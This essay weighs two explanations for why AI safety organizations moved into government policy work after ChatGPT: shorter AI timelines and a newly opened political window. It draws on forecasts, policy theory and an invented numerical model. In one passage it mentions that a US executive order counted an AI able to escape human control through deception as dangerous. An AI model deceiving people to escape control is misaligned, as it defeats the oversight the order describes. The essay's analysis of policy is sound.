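# Why AI safety organizations moved into policy after ChatGPT: shorter AI timelines or political opportunity?

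## What changed between 2022 and 2024, and the two explanations

AI safety organizations are the nonprofits, university centres, company teams and funders that work to prevent severe harm from advanced artificial intelligence, including human extinction. In 2022 most of their staff did technical research, but over the next three years the balance moved a long way toward government policy. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025), a rough count of the field's staff, puts about 300 people in technical work and 100 in non-technical work in 2022, against 600 and 500 in 2025. The two main explanations for the move are that very powerful AI was expected sooner and that governments had become willing to listen.

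### Technical work, governance work and timelines

Technical AI safety is research on making AI systems themselves behave as intended. It includes alignment, the attempt to give a system the goals its designers meant it to have, and interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model as it computes an answer. AI governance, or policy work, is research, advice, advocacy and government service aimed at the laws, standards and agreements that apply to AI. Someone who designs a test for whether a chatbot deceives its users is doing technical work. Someone who talks a ministry into requiring that test is doing governance. (The line blurs in places. The British government's AI institute tests models and also informs policy, and it appears on both sides of the count above.)

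A person's timelines are their forecast of when transformative AI, or a similar milestone, will arrive. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Someone whose forecast moves from around 2060 to around 2035 has shortened their timelines by twenty-five years, regardless of what anyone in government thinks.

Policy work predates ChatGPT. The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk dates from 2012, the Future of Life Institute from 2014, the Centre for the Governance of AI from 2018 and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology from 2019. The field's largest funder was Open Philanthropy, which became Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Its chief executive wrote in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) that it had backed AI policy experts since 2015. The question is therefore why people who had known about policy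 work for years, and in some cases had funded it, made it a higher priority and put far more into it.

### From ChatGPT to the first safety institutes

OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 as a free research preview. The public reaction was enormous, but the technology was less new than it looked. OpenAI had made the chatbot by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series, which finished training early that year (OpenAI 2022). Berger wrote that the level of public interest surprised Open Philanthropy but the underlying developments did not. Specialists who shared that reaction probably learned more from the release about public interest in AI than about the technology.

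GPT-4 was a bigger technical step than ChatGPT, and OpenAI released it less than four months later, on 14 March 2023. According to *OpenAI releases a 'still limited' GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023), the company reported top-level scores on a range of standardized tests, including the bar exam. A reasonable person could have had shorter timelines afterward and also felt that the politics of AI had changed.

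The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, then released the pause letter, dated 22 March 2023. *Pause Giant AI Experiments* asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. It called for a pause that outsiders could verify, and for governments to impose a moratorium if the labs did not agree to pause quickly. During the pause, labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols for outside experts to audit. The letter stated that it was not asking for a halt to AI development in general.

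Much of the rest of the letter proposed policies: regulators dedicated to AI, tracking of highly capable systems and large pools of computing power, watermarks to help people tell synthetic content from real, auditing, liability for harm caused by AI, and public money for technical safety research. *FLI open letter*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, listed the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell among the signers, along with Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The letter eventually gathered more than 31,000 signatures, but the labs did not pause.

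On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit that does research, field-building and advocacy, published a one-sentence statement asking the world to treat "the risk of extinction from AI" as a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The statement proposed no measures, which probably helps explain who signed it. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) listed among the signatories Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic, the heads of companies that the pause letter was meant to stop. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, the two most cited computer scientists, also signed, as did AI professors from Chinese universities and a former president of Estonia. Meta's leaders did not sign. Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, said it was not too early to put guardrails and institutions in place, and pointed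 to how little the public had thought about pandemics before COVID-19.

Governments were already acting by then. Britain had launched a Foundation Model Taskforce in April with £100 million in funding (Infosecurity Magazine, 2023). In July President Biden announced voluntary safety commitments from leading American companies. On 26 October the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, quoted the extinction sentence in full in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023), and said that leaders had a responsibility to act when so many of the technology's own developers gave such warnings. He also told people not to lose sleep over the risk, and said that Britain would not rush to regulate. The quotation directly links a safety organization's campaign to a head of government, but it does not show that the campaign caused British policy, since the taskforce was launched a month before the extinction statement.

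Four days later Biden signed Executive Order 14110. It directed over 50 federal entities to take more than 100 actions in eight areas, ranging from privacy to workers' interests, according to *Highlights of the 2023 Executive Order on Artificial Intelligence for Congress* (Harris and Jaikaran, 2024). Safety organizations cared most about the reporting rules. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), required companies to report to the government any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and to share the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do something dangerous. It also required owners of very large computing clusters to report them.

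Harris and Jaikaran cite researchers who estimated that the threshold exceeded the computing power used to train any model to date, with GPT-4 just under it, so the rule was aimed at the next generation of models. The order's definition of a dangerous model also included one that could escape human control through deception, a standard worry among alignment researchers but an unusual one in a presidential order. The reporting duties resemble the tracking demanded in the pause letter seven months before, but this is weak evidence that the letter influenced the order, because many other people were proposing similar things.

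The AI Safety Summit followed at Bletchley Park in England on 1 and 2 November 2023. About 150 people attended, according to the UK Government's *Chair's Summary of the AI Safety Summit 2023, Bletchley Park* (2023). The UK Government's published guest list, *AI Safety Summit* (2023), included the Center for AI Safety, the Future of Life Institute, the Centre for the Governance of AI, the Alignment Research Center (a technical group) and Open Philanthropy, along with ministries, universities and companies such as Meta, Nvidia and Tencent.

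Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK Government. It focused mainly on frontier AI, meaning general-purpose models that matched or exceeded the most advanced ones then in existence. The signatories saw a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm, either deliberate or unintentional" in these models. They resolved to build a shared scientific understanding of the risks, develop policies suited to each country's circumstances, support an international research network and meet again, but the declaration placed no binding obligations on companies.

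On the second day, a smaller group of ten countries and the EU, without China, met with ten AI companies. The UK Government's *Safety Testing* (2023) records their agreement to work together on testing the next generation of models before and after release. The countries at the summit also backed a report, led by Bengio, on the state of the science.

Governments set up new institutes to do the testing. Sunak launched the UK AI Safety Institute on 2 November by making the taskforce permanent. The UK Government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* described its staff as the first team inside a G7 government able to evaluate the risks of frontier models. In the same week, the U.S. Department of Commerce announced a counterpart within the federal standards agency, in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023). Japan's institute followed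 in February 2024, according to Tech Policy Press in *From Safety to Innovation*. By the time the think tank IAPS published *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, five jurisdictions, including Japan, had followed Britain and America with institutes or similar bodies. IAPS classes the British, American and Japanese bodies as technical government institutions, so a safety researcher could now join government and keep running experiments.

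### The two explanations

The Overton window is the range of ideas that people can propose in public without listeners dismissing them as extreme. Open Philanthropy, like many funders close to the field, chooses causes by their importance (how much is at stake), neglectedness (how little other people are doing about the problem), and tractability (how far additional effort would help).

According to the timeline explanation, safety organizations moved into policy because their timelines shortened. Its proponents would argue roughly that technical research takes a long time to mature, so if transformative AI is forty years off, it makes sense to fund the research and wait. If it may be only five or ten years off, the research might not be ready, and somebody has to slow the technology down or get rules in place before dangerous systems exist. Only governments can make every lab comply. On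 this view, GPT-4 convinced people who had expected to have decades that they might have much less time, and they turned to policy because anything slower would take too long. The pause letter is urgent throughout. It describes labs "locked in an out-of-control race" and answers "That point is now" to OpenAI's remark that independent review before training might become important at some point.

On the opportunity explanation, safety organizations moved into policy because governments and the public became willing to listen. People who hold this view would say that good AI policy was always worth having, but that hardly anyone in power wanted to discuss it before 2023. The pause letter insisted that advanced systems be safe beyond a reasonable doubt, and by November the official summary of an intergovernmental summit listed, as an idea for later meetings, a rule that developers prove their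 models safe before deploying them. Berger, in a review that also cites faster AI progress, wrote that the Overton window had "significantly widened". Political scientists use the term policy window for a period like this, when officials are looking for proposals and action is unusually likely. Policy windows close, and the people who use them are those who already have proposals ready. On this account, an organization whose AI timelines had not changed would still have had good reason to hire policy staff in 2023.

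The two explanations could both be true, and the same events contributed to both. The second is partly circular, because safety organizations helped create the political opportunity. They produced the letter and the statement, and Berger credits Open Philanthropy's grantees with contributions to the summit and the executive order. This work was already part of the move into policy that the opportunity is supposed to explain. Other causes may have mattered too, including the collapse in late 2022 of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of the field, and growing pessimism about whether alignment research would succeed.

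The answer matters first for judging whether the move was sound. If shorter timelines drove it, that depends on how good the forecasts were and whether laws can take effect faster than research can. If political opportunity drove it, the forecasts matter much less than whether officials were interested enough to produce lasting rules and whether the safety organizations had proposals worth adopting.

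The two explanations also imply different conditions under which an organization would have reason to leave policy work or cut it back. President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, according to a note in CounselStack's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, and a further order, published eleven days later (Federal Register, 2025), required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. These changes gave organizations that had entered American policy because policymakers were receptive a reason to reconsider. Organizations that had entered because time was short had no such reason unless they had also come to think that there was more time, or that nothing they did in Washington could work.

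## How each cause would work, and what each predicts

Both explanations involve several steps between an event such as ChatGPT's release and a new policy hire, and some of those steps are weaker than they look.

### From a nearer deadline to policy work

Suppose someone who expected transformative AI in thirty years now expects it in ten. A project that produces results only after the AI arrives is worth little or nothing to them, so the earlier date reduces the value of the slowest projects most. *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to very capable AI, gives the example of outreach to high-school and college students. Most of those students will be too late to help if AI companies fully automate their own research by the end of 2027, but they may be running the field if that happens in 2045.

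Shorter timelines would lead a forecaster to policy work only if they also believed that technical research is mostly slow and policy is mostly fast. The first belief is plausible for ambitious research, such as a general theory of how to give a machine the right goals. It is much less plausible for testing today's models, or for working out how to use existing safety techniques, which Forethought ranks as most valuable on short timelines. So a researcher alarmed by GPT-4 might switch from a slow research project to a quick one instead of moving into policy.

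The second belief is less well supported, because laws are slow too. The European Union's AI Act was out for public consultation in August 2021 but didn't become law until 2024. Executive action is quicker, but Biden's order on AI lasted less than fifteen months. People in a hurry often have to choose between a quick measure and a durable one.

At least one person who took short timelines seriously thought they weakened the case for policy work, which is the opposite of what the timeline explanation needs. On 19 December 2022, less than three weeks after ChatGPT came out, simeon_c compared the best strategies for a world that gets AGI before 2030 with the best ones for a world that gets it later (*AGI Timelines in Governance*, 2022). AGI is artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. simeon_c put a 70% chance on national policy having no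 strong positive effect if AGI came before 2030, where a strong effect meant something like forcing labs to isolate their most advanced models during training.

The reasoning was that politicians act when voters care, and that a big enough shift in public opinion would probably take more than seven years. Companies looked more promising because only a handful could plausibly build AGI in that time, and every researcher inside one who started to take the risks seriously would help immediately. Working with national governments was listed as an option for people who expected AGI after 2030.

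Governments took an interest within months, much faster than that argument implied. They did not force anyone to isolate a model, though, so the 70% estimate has held up better than the reasoning behind it. A reader who agreed with the post in December 2022 and took a policy job the following summer would already have had short timelines, but would have changed their view of governments in between.

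Short timelines better explain a move into policy if the policies in question could delay the deadline. A successful pause gives every other project more time, and an extra year is worth more to someone who expects to have five than to someone who expects to have forty. The 2023 pause letter fits this reasoning well. A reporting rule or a government testing institute fits it less well, since neither slows AI development by itself, though either might help a government decide to slow it later.

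Shorter timelines should also change which policy work people choose. Forethought notes that backing candidates for state or junior national office is more valuable if timelines are longer, because the candidates need years to reach senior positions. The same is true of training graduates to become officials. An organization that talks about urgency while building a ten-year pipeline of junior staff is either hedging or acting for some other reason.

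Hedging is reasonable because most people's timelines span a wide range of dates. If the range is wide enough, moving its midpoint by two years changes the chance of AI arriving by any particular date by only a few percentage points. Forethought's *Broad Timelines* argues for planning around the whole range, with a portfolio of work across the field. Someone who plans this way and then shortens their timelines slightly should shift only a little of their effort, so a large move would need a large revision or some other cause to justify it.

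### Kingdon's theory of the policy window

The opportunity explanation draws on a theory that the American political scientist John Kingdon set out in *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984). Kingdon built it from watching how health care and transportation topics came to the federal government's attention, according to Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity*. Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) explain in *Multiple streams analysis* that he treated noticing a problem, working out options and picking one as separate streams that can happen in any order. He rejected the textbook picture of policymaking, in which these are steps in a fixed sequence, with an official noticing the problem and then picking the best of the options the bureaucracy has worked out.

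The problem stream concerns which problems get officials' attention. Officials have time for only a few of the many problems they could worry about, and their attention shifts from one to another. A focusing event (a sudden, highly visible event such as a disaster) can cause a shift. But Kingdon thought that attention to even a major event tends to fade unless the event confirms a worry people already had in the back of their minds.

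In the policy stream, researchers, congressional staff, analysts and interest groups circulate proposals, often for years. They revise an idea until it looks workable, affordable and acceptable to other specialists, and until elected politicians might accept it. Political attention shifts faster than this, so a solution usually has to exist before anyone important asks for it.

In the politics stream, a new government, a change in the balance of Congress or a swing in the national mood can give politicians a motive to consider something they ignored the year before.

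When the three streams come together, a policy window opens, and someone has to use it. Kingdon called these people policy entrepreneurs. DeLeo, Zohlnhöfer and Zahariadis, in *Multiple Streams and Policy Ambiguity*, define them as individuals who put considerable time, energy and resources into changing the agenda. In Kingdon's words, "advocates lie in wait in and around government with their solutions at hand", looking for a problem to attach them to. Most windows close before anyone uses them. A window can close because the problem appears fixed, the crisis passes, a key official leaves, or nobody settles on a single proposal, according to Commons Library's *Assessing and Opening Policy Windows*. Some policies reach the agenda but governments never adopt them, and Signé (2026), in *From Agenda Setting to Policy Adoption*, treats why this happens as a separate question.

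Several scholars have applied the theory to AI. Schiff's *Looking through a policy window* analysed 63 strategic documents on AI that the US government put together between 2016 and 2020, and found that they paid very little attention to focusing events or to signs of social and ethical problems. This suggests that Washington had an AI policy before ChatGPT, but had not developed it in response to a crisis.

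Khanal, Zhang and Taeihagh (2024), in *Why and How is the Power of Big Tech Increasing*, treat ChatGPT's launch as a focusing event and argue that it increased the power of the large technology companies. Their later paper, *The rise of Big Tech as super policy entrepreneurs* (2026), describes companies working across all of Kingdon's streams at once. This matters for the opportunity explanation because a minister who suddenly wants to talk about AI will talk to Google and Microsoft too, so a safety group's chance of success may rise much less than the number of meetings it gets.

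The European case fits Kingdon's theory best because the concern and an open bill both existed before ChatGPT drew attention to the problem. The European Commission's draft of the AI Act sorted AI by use, so that a hiring tool counted as high-risk and a chatbot faced only light transparency rules. The draft did not address general-purpose models. In Tech Policy Press' *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, the Future of Life Institute says that it and others warned about this gap in the 2021 consultation, and that ChatGPT later made the problem "politically impossible to ignore". The European Parliament was still considering the bill then, which the Berkman Klein Center (2023) calls a timely opportunity to add provisions.

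The Future of Life Institute has a stake in this account, but the sequence of dates supports it. The case is still imperfect evidence for the opportunity explanation, because the institute was working on European policy more than a year before ChatGPT. The political opening made that work more valuable but did not bring the institute into policy.

Cheung (2025), in *Generative AI, generating crisis*, found that the UK changed its approach to governing AI in response to a perceived crisis and to talk of a threat to humanity. If Cheung is right, this political opening was unusually well suited to organizations that worry about extinction, and much more useful to them than one about copyright or school essays would have been.

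Kingdon's theory explains when governments act, so the opportunity explanation needs a further step, in which organizations notice the opening and move staff and money toward it. Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, describes this step: after ChatGPT, policy organizations concerned with the risks of frontier AI saw a window opening and put a lot of work into using it. Leicht works at an AI policy think tank and was writing two years later, so this is an informed observer's account, not a record of what anyone decided at the time. The theory also allows for latecomers. Cairney and Zahariadis note that when major legislation looks likely to pass, many new participants try to join in. An opening could therefore explain both why old policy groups grew and why people who had never done policy work started doing it.

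The framework's weak point is that anyone can find a window in hindsight, by saying that one was open if a law passed and that it closed early if the law failed. Specialists often make this complaint. DeLeo and colleagues counted 334 articles applying the framework between 2014 and 2022, and report criticism that such work often fails to define or measure its key concepts. Cairney (2017), in *Three habits of successful policy entrepreneurs*, wrote that most scholars apply it superficially. For AI safety, a sensible precaution is to look for signs of openness that safety groups did not produce themselves. A parliament already rewriting a bill is stronger evidence than press coverage of the pause letter.

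### An invented example

Some made-up numbers help to show how large each cause would have to be. Suppose an organization can fund either a research project or a policy campaign, and values each one like this:

value = chance of success × chance that transformative AI arrives after the work pays off

Research takes ten years and has a 10% chance of success, while a policy campaign takes three years and has a 2% chance. The organization starts with long timelines, putting an 85% chance on AI being more than ten years away and a 97% chance on it being more than three years away. The last column shows the policy campaign if it takes eight years instead of three.

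| Situation | Research, 10 years | Policy, 3 years | Policy, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long timelines, no opening | 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 | 0.02 × 0.97 = 0.019 | 0.02 × 0.88 = 0.018 |
| Moderate shortening alone | 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.070 | 0.02 × 0.95 = 0.019 | 0.02 × 0.76 = 0.015 |
| Opening alone | 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.085 | 0.10 × 0.97 = 0.097 | 0.10 × 0.88 = 0.088 |
| Severe shortening alone | 0.10 × 0.10 = 0.010 | 0.02 × 0.70 = 0.014 | 0.02 × 0.20 = 0.004 |

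For the three-year campaign, research is worth more than four times as much as policy if timelines are long. Moderately shorter timelines narrow the gap, but research is still worth much more. A political opening that raises policy's chance of success from 2% to 10% makes policy worth more than research, even though nobody's forecast has changed.

A severe shortening of timelines also makes policy the better option, but both options lose value, and research loses nearly all of its value. Research starts out five times as likely to succeed, so timelines alone can reverse the ranking only if AI is more than five times as likely to be over three years away as to be over ten years away. Under the severe forecast it is seven times as likely (0.70 against 0.10), and under the moderate one about 1.4 times.

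If policy takes eight years, the severe shortening no longer favors it, with research worth 0.010 and policy 0.004. The opening still puts policy slightly ahead, at 0.088 to research's 0.085. The timeline explanation therefore depends heavily on people having believed that policy was fast, much more than the opportunity explanation does.

Other causes can produce the same result. If the organization becomes less confident in alignment research and lowers its estimate of the chance of success from 10% to 2%, research falls to 0.017, below the three-year campaign at 0.019, with no change in timelines or politics.

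The example treats success in research and success in policy as equally valuable, and it doesn't count any extra time that policy might gain. It also assumes that the organization puts everything into one option, whereas a real organization would split its budget, since the tenth policy hire usually adds less than the first. Finally, it ignores that a political opportunity can pass. A group that thinks research is somewhat better overall might still do policy first, because the research can be done in two years, when the minister may no longer be interested. This favors the opportunity explanation, unless timelines are so short that research cannot wait either.

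### One event behind both causes

The two explanations are hard to tell apart mainly because the same events may have both shortened timelines and created political opportunities. If someone tried GPT-4 in March 2023, received an invitation to brief a parliamentary committee the next morning and took a policy job in June, the timing fits either explanation. Even if the invitation alone caused the move, shorter timelines would still correlate with moves into policy across the field, because both followed from GPT-4. A survey could therefore find that everyone who moved had shortened their forecast, even if the forecasts made no difference.

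The two causes can also reinforce each other. If shortened forecasts prompted some of the developers' warnings that Sunak cited in his October 2023 speech, then one group's timelines helped create the political opportunity that another group used. An organization could have entered policy because Geoffrey Hinton's forecast had shortened, even if its own had not changed.

A cause drove the move into policy if, without it and with everything else in 2023 unchanged, the move would have been much smaller or much later. The test for shorter timelines is to imagine a 2023 in which officials are just as curious about AI but safety researchers still expect advanced AI to be forty years away. The test for the political opening is to imagine a 2023 in which forecasts shorten just as they did but no officials respond to safety organizations.

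Shorter timelines and political opportunity might both explain the move. In the invented example, the political opening multiplies policy's chance of success and the timeline forecast multiplies the value of whatever succeeds in time, so the two effects multiply as well. If a slightly weaker opening raises policy's chance to 8% instead of 10%, research is still worth more under long timelines, by 0.085 to 0.078. A moderate shortening of timelines alone also leaves research well ahead. With both changes, policy is worth more, by 0.076 to 0.070. Neither change is enough alone and both are necessary, so it makes no sense to attribute 40% of the result to timelines and the rest to politics.

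Either cause can also be enough on its own to put policy ahead. With a severe shortening and the full opening together, the three-year campaign is worth 0.070 and research 0.010, a ratio of seven to one. Policy is worth 1.4 times as much as research with the severe shortening alone, and about 1.1 times as much with the opening alone. Because policy stays ahead when either cause is removed, a crude yes-or-no test would suggest that neither mattered. The definition is therefore based on how much smaller the move would have been without each cause. An organization that splits its budget would do far more policy work with both causes than with either alone.

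Timelines can also change how much a given political opportunity is worth. Leicht argues that whether safety groups pushed too hard in 2023 and 2024 depends on what they were aiming for. If they believed this was their only chance to get the regulation they thought necessary, they should if anything have pushed harder. If they expected more chances, they used up credibility they would need later. People who expect transformative AI within five years have more reason to see an opportunity as the last one. So a group may have entered policy because an opportunity arose, and then pushed as hard as it could because of its timelines.

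Cases where only one of the causes changed can separate their effects. Some people shortened their timelines before ChatGPT, when few officials were interested. Others kept long timelines through 2023. Some governments became receptive earlier or more widely than others, and in January 2025 the American government became much less receptive for reasons that had little to do with AI timelines.

### What each explanation predicts

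Both explanations predict a burst of policy work in 2023, so the burst doesn't show which is right. The reasons people gave for moving into policy are more informative, but people choose reasons to suit their audience. A funder reporting to the public may prefer to cite a wider Overton window than to say that the world could change beyond recognition in ten years, and a campaigner may prefer the reverse. A reason that someone wrote down before they moved, or gave to colleagues who already shared their worries, deserves more weight than one in a fundraising appeal.

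Conduct after a political reversal is harder to fake but still easy to misread, since organizations keep staff and offices out of inertia. Staying also does not refute the opportunity explanation. Kingdon's advocates spend most of their careers waiting for an opening, so a group that came for one might keep a few people on to improve its proposals until the next. A group would be evidence against the explanation if it kept spending at full strength on a government that had plainly stopped listening, even though the group expected no change.

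| Evidence | If shorter timelines drove the move | If political opportunity drove it |
|---|---|---|
| Dates | People move soon after their own forecasts shorten, even if that happened before ChatGPT | People move after officials start asking for proposals, and sooner in countries where officials asked sooner |
| Who moves | Those whose forecasts shortened most. Some of them go to AI companies instead of into policy, and people with long timelines stay in research | Those with political contacts or finished proposals go first and newcomers follow, whatever their timelines |
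| Stated reasons | Research will not be ready in time, or somebody has to slow AI down | Officials are interested, the Overton window is wider, and proposals now have a chance |
| Conduct after a reversal | They carry on, or switch to whatever works faster, unless their timelines lengthen or they decide that policy cannot work | They cut back, turn to a more receptive government, or keep a small staff and wait |

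## When forecasts shortened, and whose

Shorter timelines could have caused the move into policy only if they came first. Some of the field's forecasting specialists had already shortened their timelines when ChatGPT came out, but most AI researchers had not. The people who set budgets and hired staff matter most here, but they left the poorest record of when they changed their minds.

### Cotra's forecasts of 2020 and 2022

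Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, posted a long draft report in September 2020 on when transformative AI would arrive. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) explains the method. Training GPT-3, the most advanced model of the time, had taken about 10^23 operations. Cotra estimated how many operations transformative AI would take and how fast the affordable number was growing, then used both estimates to work out a date.

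Nobody knew how much computation it would take, so Cotra made several guesses from biology, which is why people call the report "bio anchors". One guess started from the computing capacity of a human brain, and another from all the computation in animal brains throughout evolution. She weighted the guesses, projected future spending, chip prices and algorithmic efficiency, and got a median of about 2050, with a 15% chance by 2036.

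In August 2022 Cotra published a new forecast with a median of about 2040. It gave probabilities of 15% by 2030, 35% by 2036 and 60% by 2050, which roughly tripled her earlier odds for 2036.

Her most important reason was that the AI she was forecasting no longer had to be as capable. In 2020 she had required it to do almost anything a remote worker can, especially scientific research. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the faster research would soon produce the more capable system. If the field needed ten years to build an AI scientist, and automation made its research ten times as fast, it would take one year.

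A narrower job probably takes a smaller model and cheaper training. Cotra had also assumed that transformative AI would need to learn unfamiliar skills about as efficiently as people do, and training an AI to do that looked very expensive. An AI that mostly writes code could manage without this ability, so she gave more weight to the possibility that something like a much larger GPT-3 would be enough.

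The other reasons were smaller. She had underestimated, by a factor of nearly ten, how much computation a dollar bought in 2020. She also thought profitable AI products would probably attract more investment in chips and algorithms than past trends implied. Deep learning hadn't stalled since 2020, though it could have, and progress on some benchmarks had been much faster than forecasters expected.

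Cotra also saw one reason for longer timelines. She was somewhat surprised that companies had not done more to commercialize language models, and she took this as a sign that the models were less impressive than they seemed, or harder to make money from. OpenAI released ChatGPT three months later. The release therefore gave even a specialist new information, though for Cotra's argument it mainly weakened this reason for longer timelines.

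She also wrote down what she expected to do differently. The biggest change was being more forceful, and "less sheepish", about urgency when recruiting people to work on AI safety or policy. In theory, Open Philanthropy should also have moved money to AI from causes such as pandemics, but it already lacked the staff to find and assess as many AI grants as it wanted to make. Her main new strategic idea concerned how much alignment research people might get done with fairly limited AI systems in the last months before dangerous ones. So shortening her forecast by ten years made her expect to recruit harder for both safety and policy work, but did not lead her to conclude that the field should turn to governments.

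The shortening was also modest compared with what the invented example above required. In that example, timelines alone favored policy only if the probability that AI was more than three years away was over five times the probability that it was more than ten years away. Cotra's 2022 figures imply probabilities of roughly 90% and nearly 80%, a ratio of about 1.2. No plausible change to the example's numbers makes 1.2 look like enough.

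### Davidson's model and the delay before publication

Tom Davidson, Cotra's colleague, built a model that added a feedback loop to her framework. As AI takes over more of AI research, progress speeds up, which produces AI that can take over still more. According to Astral Codex Ten, this moved the median from 2053 to 2043. Cotra credited Davidson's research for part of her own update, so the two forecasts shouldn't count as independent evidence.

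Davidson published the model in early 2023, about two months after ChatGPT's release, but ChatGPT did not prompt it. In the replies to the December 2025 post *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, a contributor who had done much of the engineering recalled that the basic model and argument were in a spreadsheet by December 2021. Davidson then spent a year adding features, answering feedback and checking robustness, and the report was essentially final well before ChatGPT's release.

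Another commenter pointed out that Open Philanthropy's big research reports usually took more than a year and ended with slow expert review. A large organization could hardly have noticed that short timelines had become respectable, changed its strategy and polished a suppressed report, all in two months. These recollections come from people friendly to the project, but the point about review times is hard to dispute.

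Both forecasts turned out to be too slow, mostly because they underestimated growth in effective computing power (the amount of computation, adjusted for better algorithms). Astral Codex Ten reports that Cotra and Davidson expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but later data put the growth at 10.7-fold. Algorithms had improved by about 200% a year instead of the expected 30%. With the corrected numbers, Davidson's model gives 2030. Astral Codex Ten wrote in 2026 that even 2043 seemed late, and toward the end of that year many specialists' forecasts pointed to the late 2020s.

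### Metaculus and the AI Impacts surveys

Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from volunteers, had two well-known questions on artificial general intelligence. For the easier one, volunteers forecast when somebody would announce a "weakly general" system, meaning a single AI that could pass a version of the Turing test, solve language puzzles, do well on SAT mathematics and learn an old video game. The harder one required a long adversarial conversation and enough dexterity to assemble a model car.

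Over a few weeks in April and May 2022, the median on the easier question fell from the early 2040s to around the end of the 2020s. The median on the harder question fell too, and stood at about 2040 when ChatGPT came out. The likely cause was a run of technical results that spring: Google's language model PaLM, OpenAI's image generator DALL-E 2, and DeepMind's Gato, a single network that could play games, caption pictures and control a robot arm.

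Few politicians had heard of any of these systems, so this episode is close to a case in which timelines shortened while officials stayed as uninterested as before. If shorter timelines had been enough by themselves, policy hiring should have started to rise in the second half of 2022. This is a weak test, since organizations rarely change direction in six months, but a rise in hiring then would be evidence for the timeline explanation.

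Metaculus is also a better guide to the safety field than to the wider world. One commenter on *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs* noted that its users are disproportionately people already worried about AI risk. Another compared Cotra's predictions with those of superforecasters from outside that group, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In 2022 the superforecasters expected the most expensive training run of 2030 to cost about $100 million, while Cotra's 2020 report had predicted billion-dollar runs by 2025.

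AI researchers as a group were also slow to change their forecasts. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed them in mid-2022 and again in autumn 2023. Both surveys asked when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", assuming science continues without major disruption. In 2022, 738 researchers who had published at either of two leading machine learning conferences replied, and their combined forecast was a 50% chance by about 2060. The forecast from the same question in 2016 was 2061, so the date had moved only one year earlier over six years that included the release of GPT-3.

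The 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers from six leading venues produced a forecast of 2047, thirteen years earlier than the forecast from little more than a year before. Open Philanthropy helped pay for the survey. Good Ventures' *AI Impacts — Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) records a $345,000 grant, recommended that August.

The dates themselves are not very trustworthy. AI Impacts asked some respondents a differently worded question, about when machines could do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, and in 2023 the answer was 2116. The answers to two questions that mean nearly the same thing were 69 years apart. The change between surveys is better evidence than the date from either one because the wording stayed the same, though the wider pool of researchers may explain some of the change. Only about one in six of the people contacted replied each time.

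| Forecaster | When | Milestone | Even odds by about |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 2020 | Transformative AI | 2050 |
| Metaculus, easier question | Early 2022 | Weakly general AI | Early 2040s |
| Metaculus, easier question | May 2022 | Weakly general AI | End of the 2020s |
| AI Impacts survey | Mid-2022 | Machines better at every task | 2060 |
| Cotra | August 2022 | Transformative AI | 2040 |
| Davidson | Final before ChatGPT, published early 2023 | Cotra's milestone, with feedback | 2043 |
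| AI Impacts survey | Autumn 2023 | Machines better at every task | 2047 |

The milestones differ between series, so forecast dates can be compared only within each one. People who followed AI forecasting closely shortened their timelines in the year or so before ChatGPT's release, while the broader research community did so mostly in the year after.

### The dispute of December 2025

A published forecast doesn't prove that anyone based spending on it. On 20 December 2025, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the oldest alignment research groups, started an argument about whether beliefs about AI had driven funding. Yudkowsky (2025) accused Open Philanthropy, and effective altruists more broadly, of having held badly mistaken beliefs before ChatGPT. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most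 good, and much of the safety field's money comes from it.) He said that they expected AGI in thirty years or more and put the chance of ruin at 10% or less, and that these beliefs determined funding decisions.

Yudkowsky asked insiders to prove him wrong by showing that, before ChatGPT's release, someone with shorter timelines or a more pessimistic outlook had directed substantial grants, or that Open Philanthropy had put its reputation behind such views. Permission to disagree in meetings didn't count. Neither did opinions voiced after the release, because, as he wrote in a comment collected in *All of EliezerYudkowsky's Comments + Replies*, ChatGPT had "moved the Overton window" and changed which opinions were met with contempt.

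He was roughly right about what Open Philanthropy believed. A researcher with some inside knowledge, who had worked at a centre it funded, estimated that around 2020 its median timeline was about thirty years and it saw a 10% chance of ruin. The disagreement was over whether those views determined its grants.

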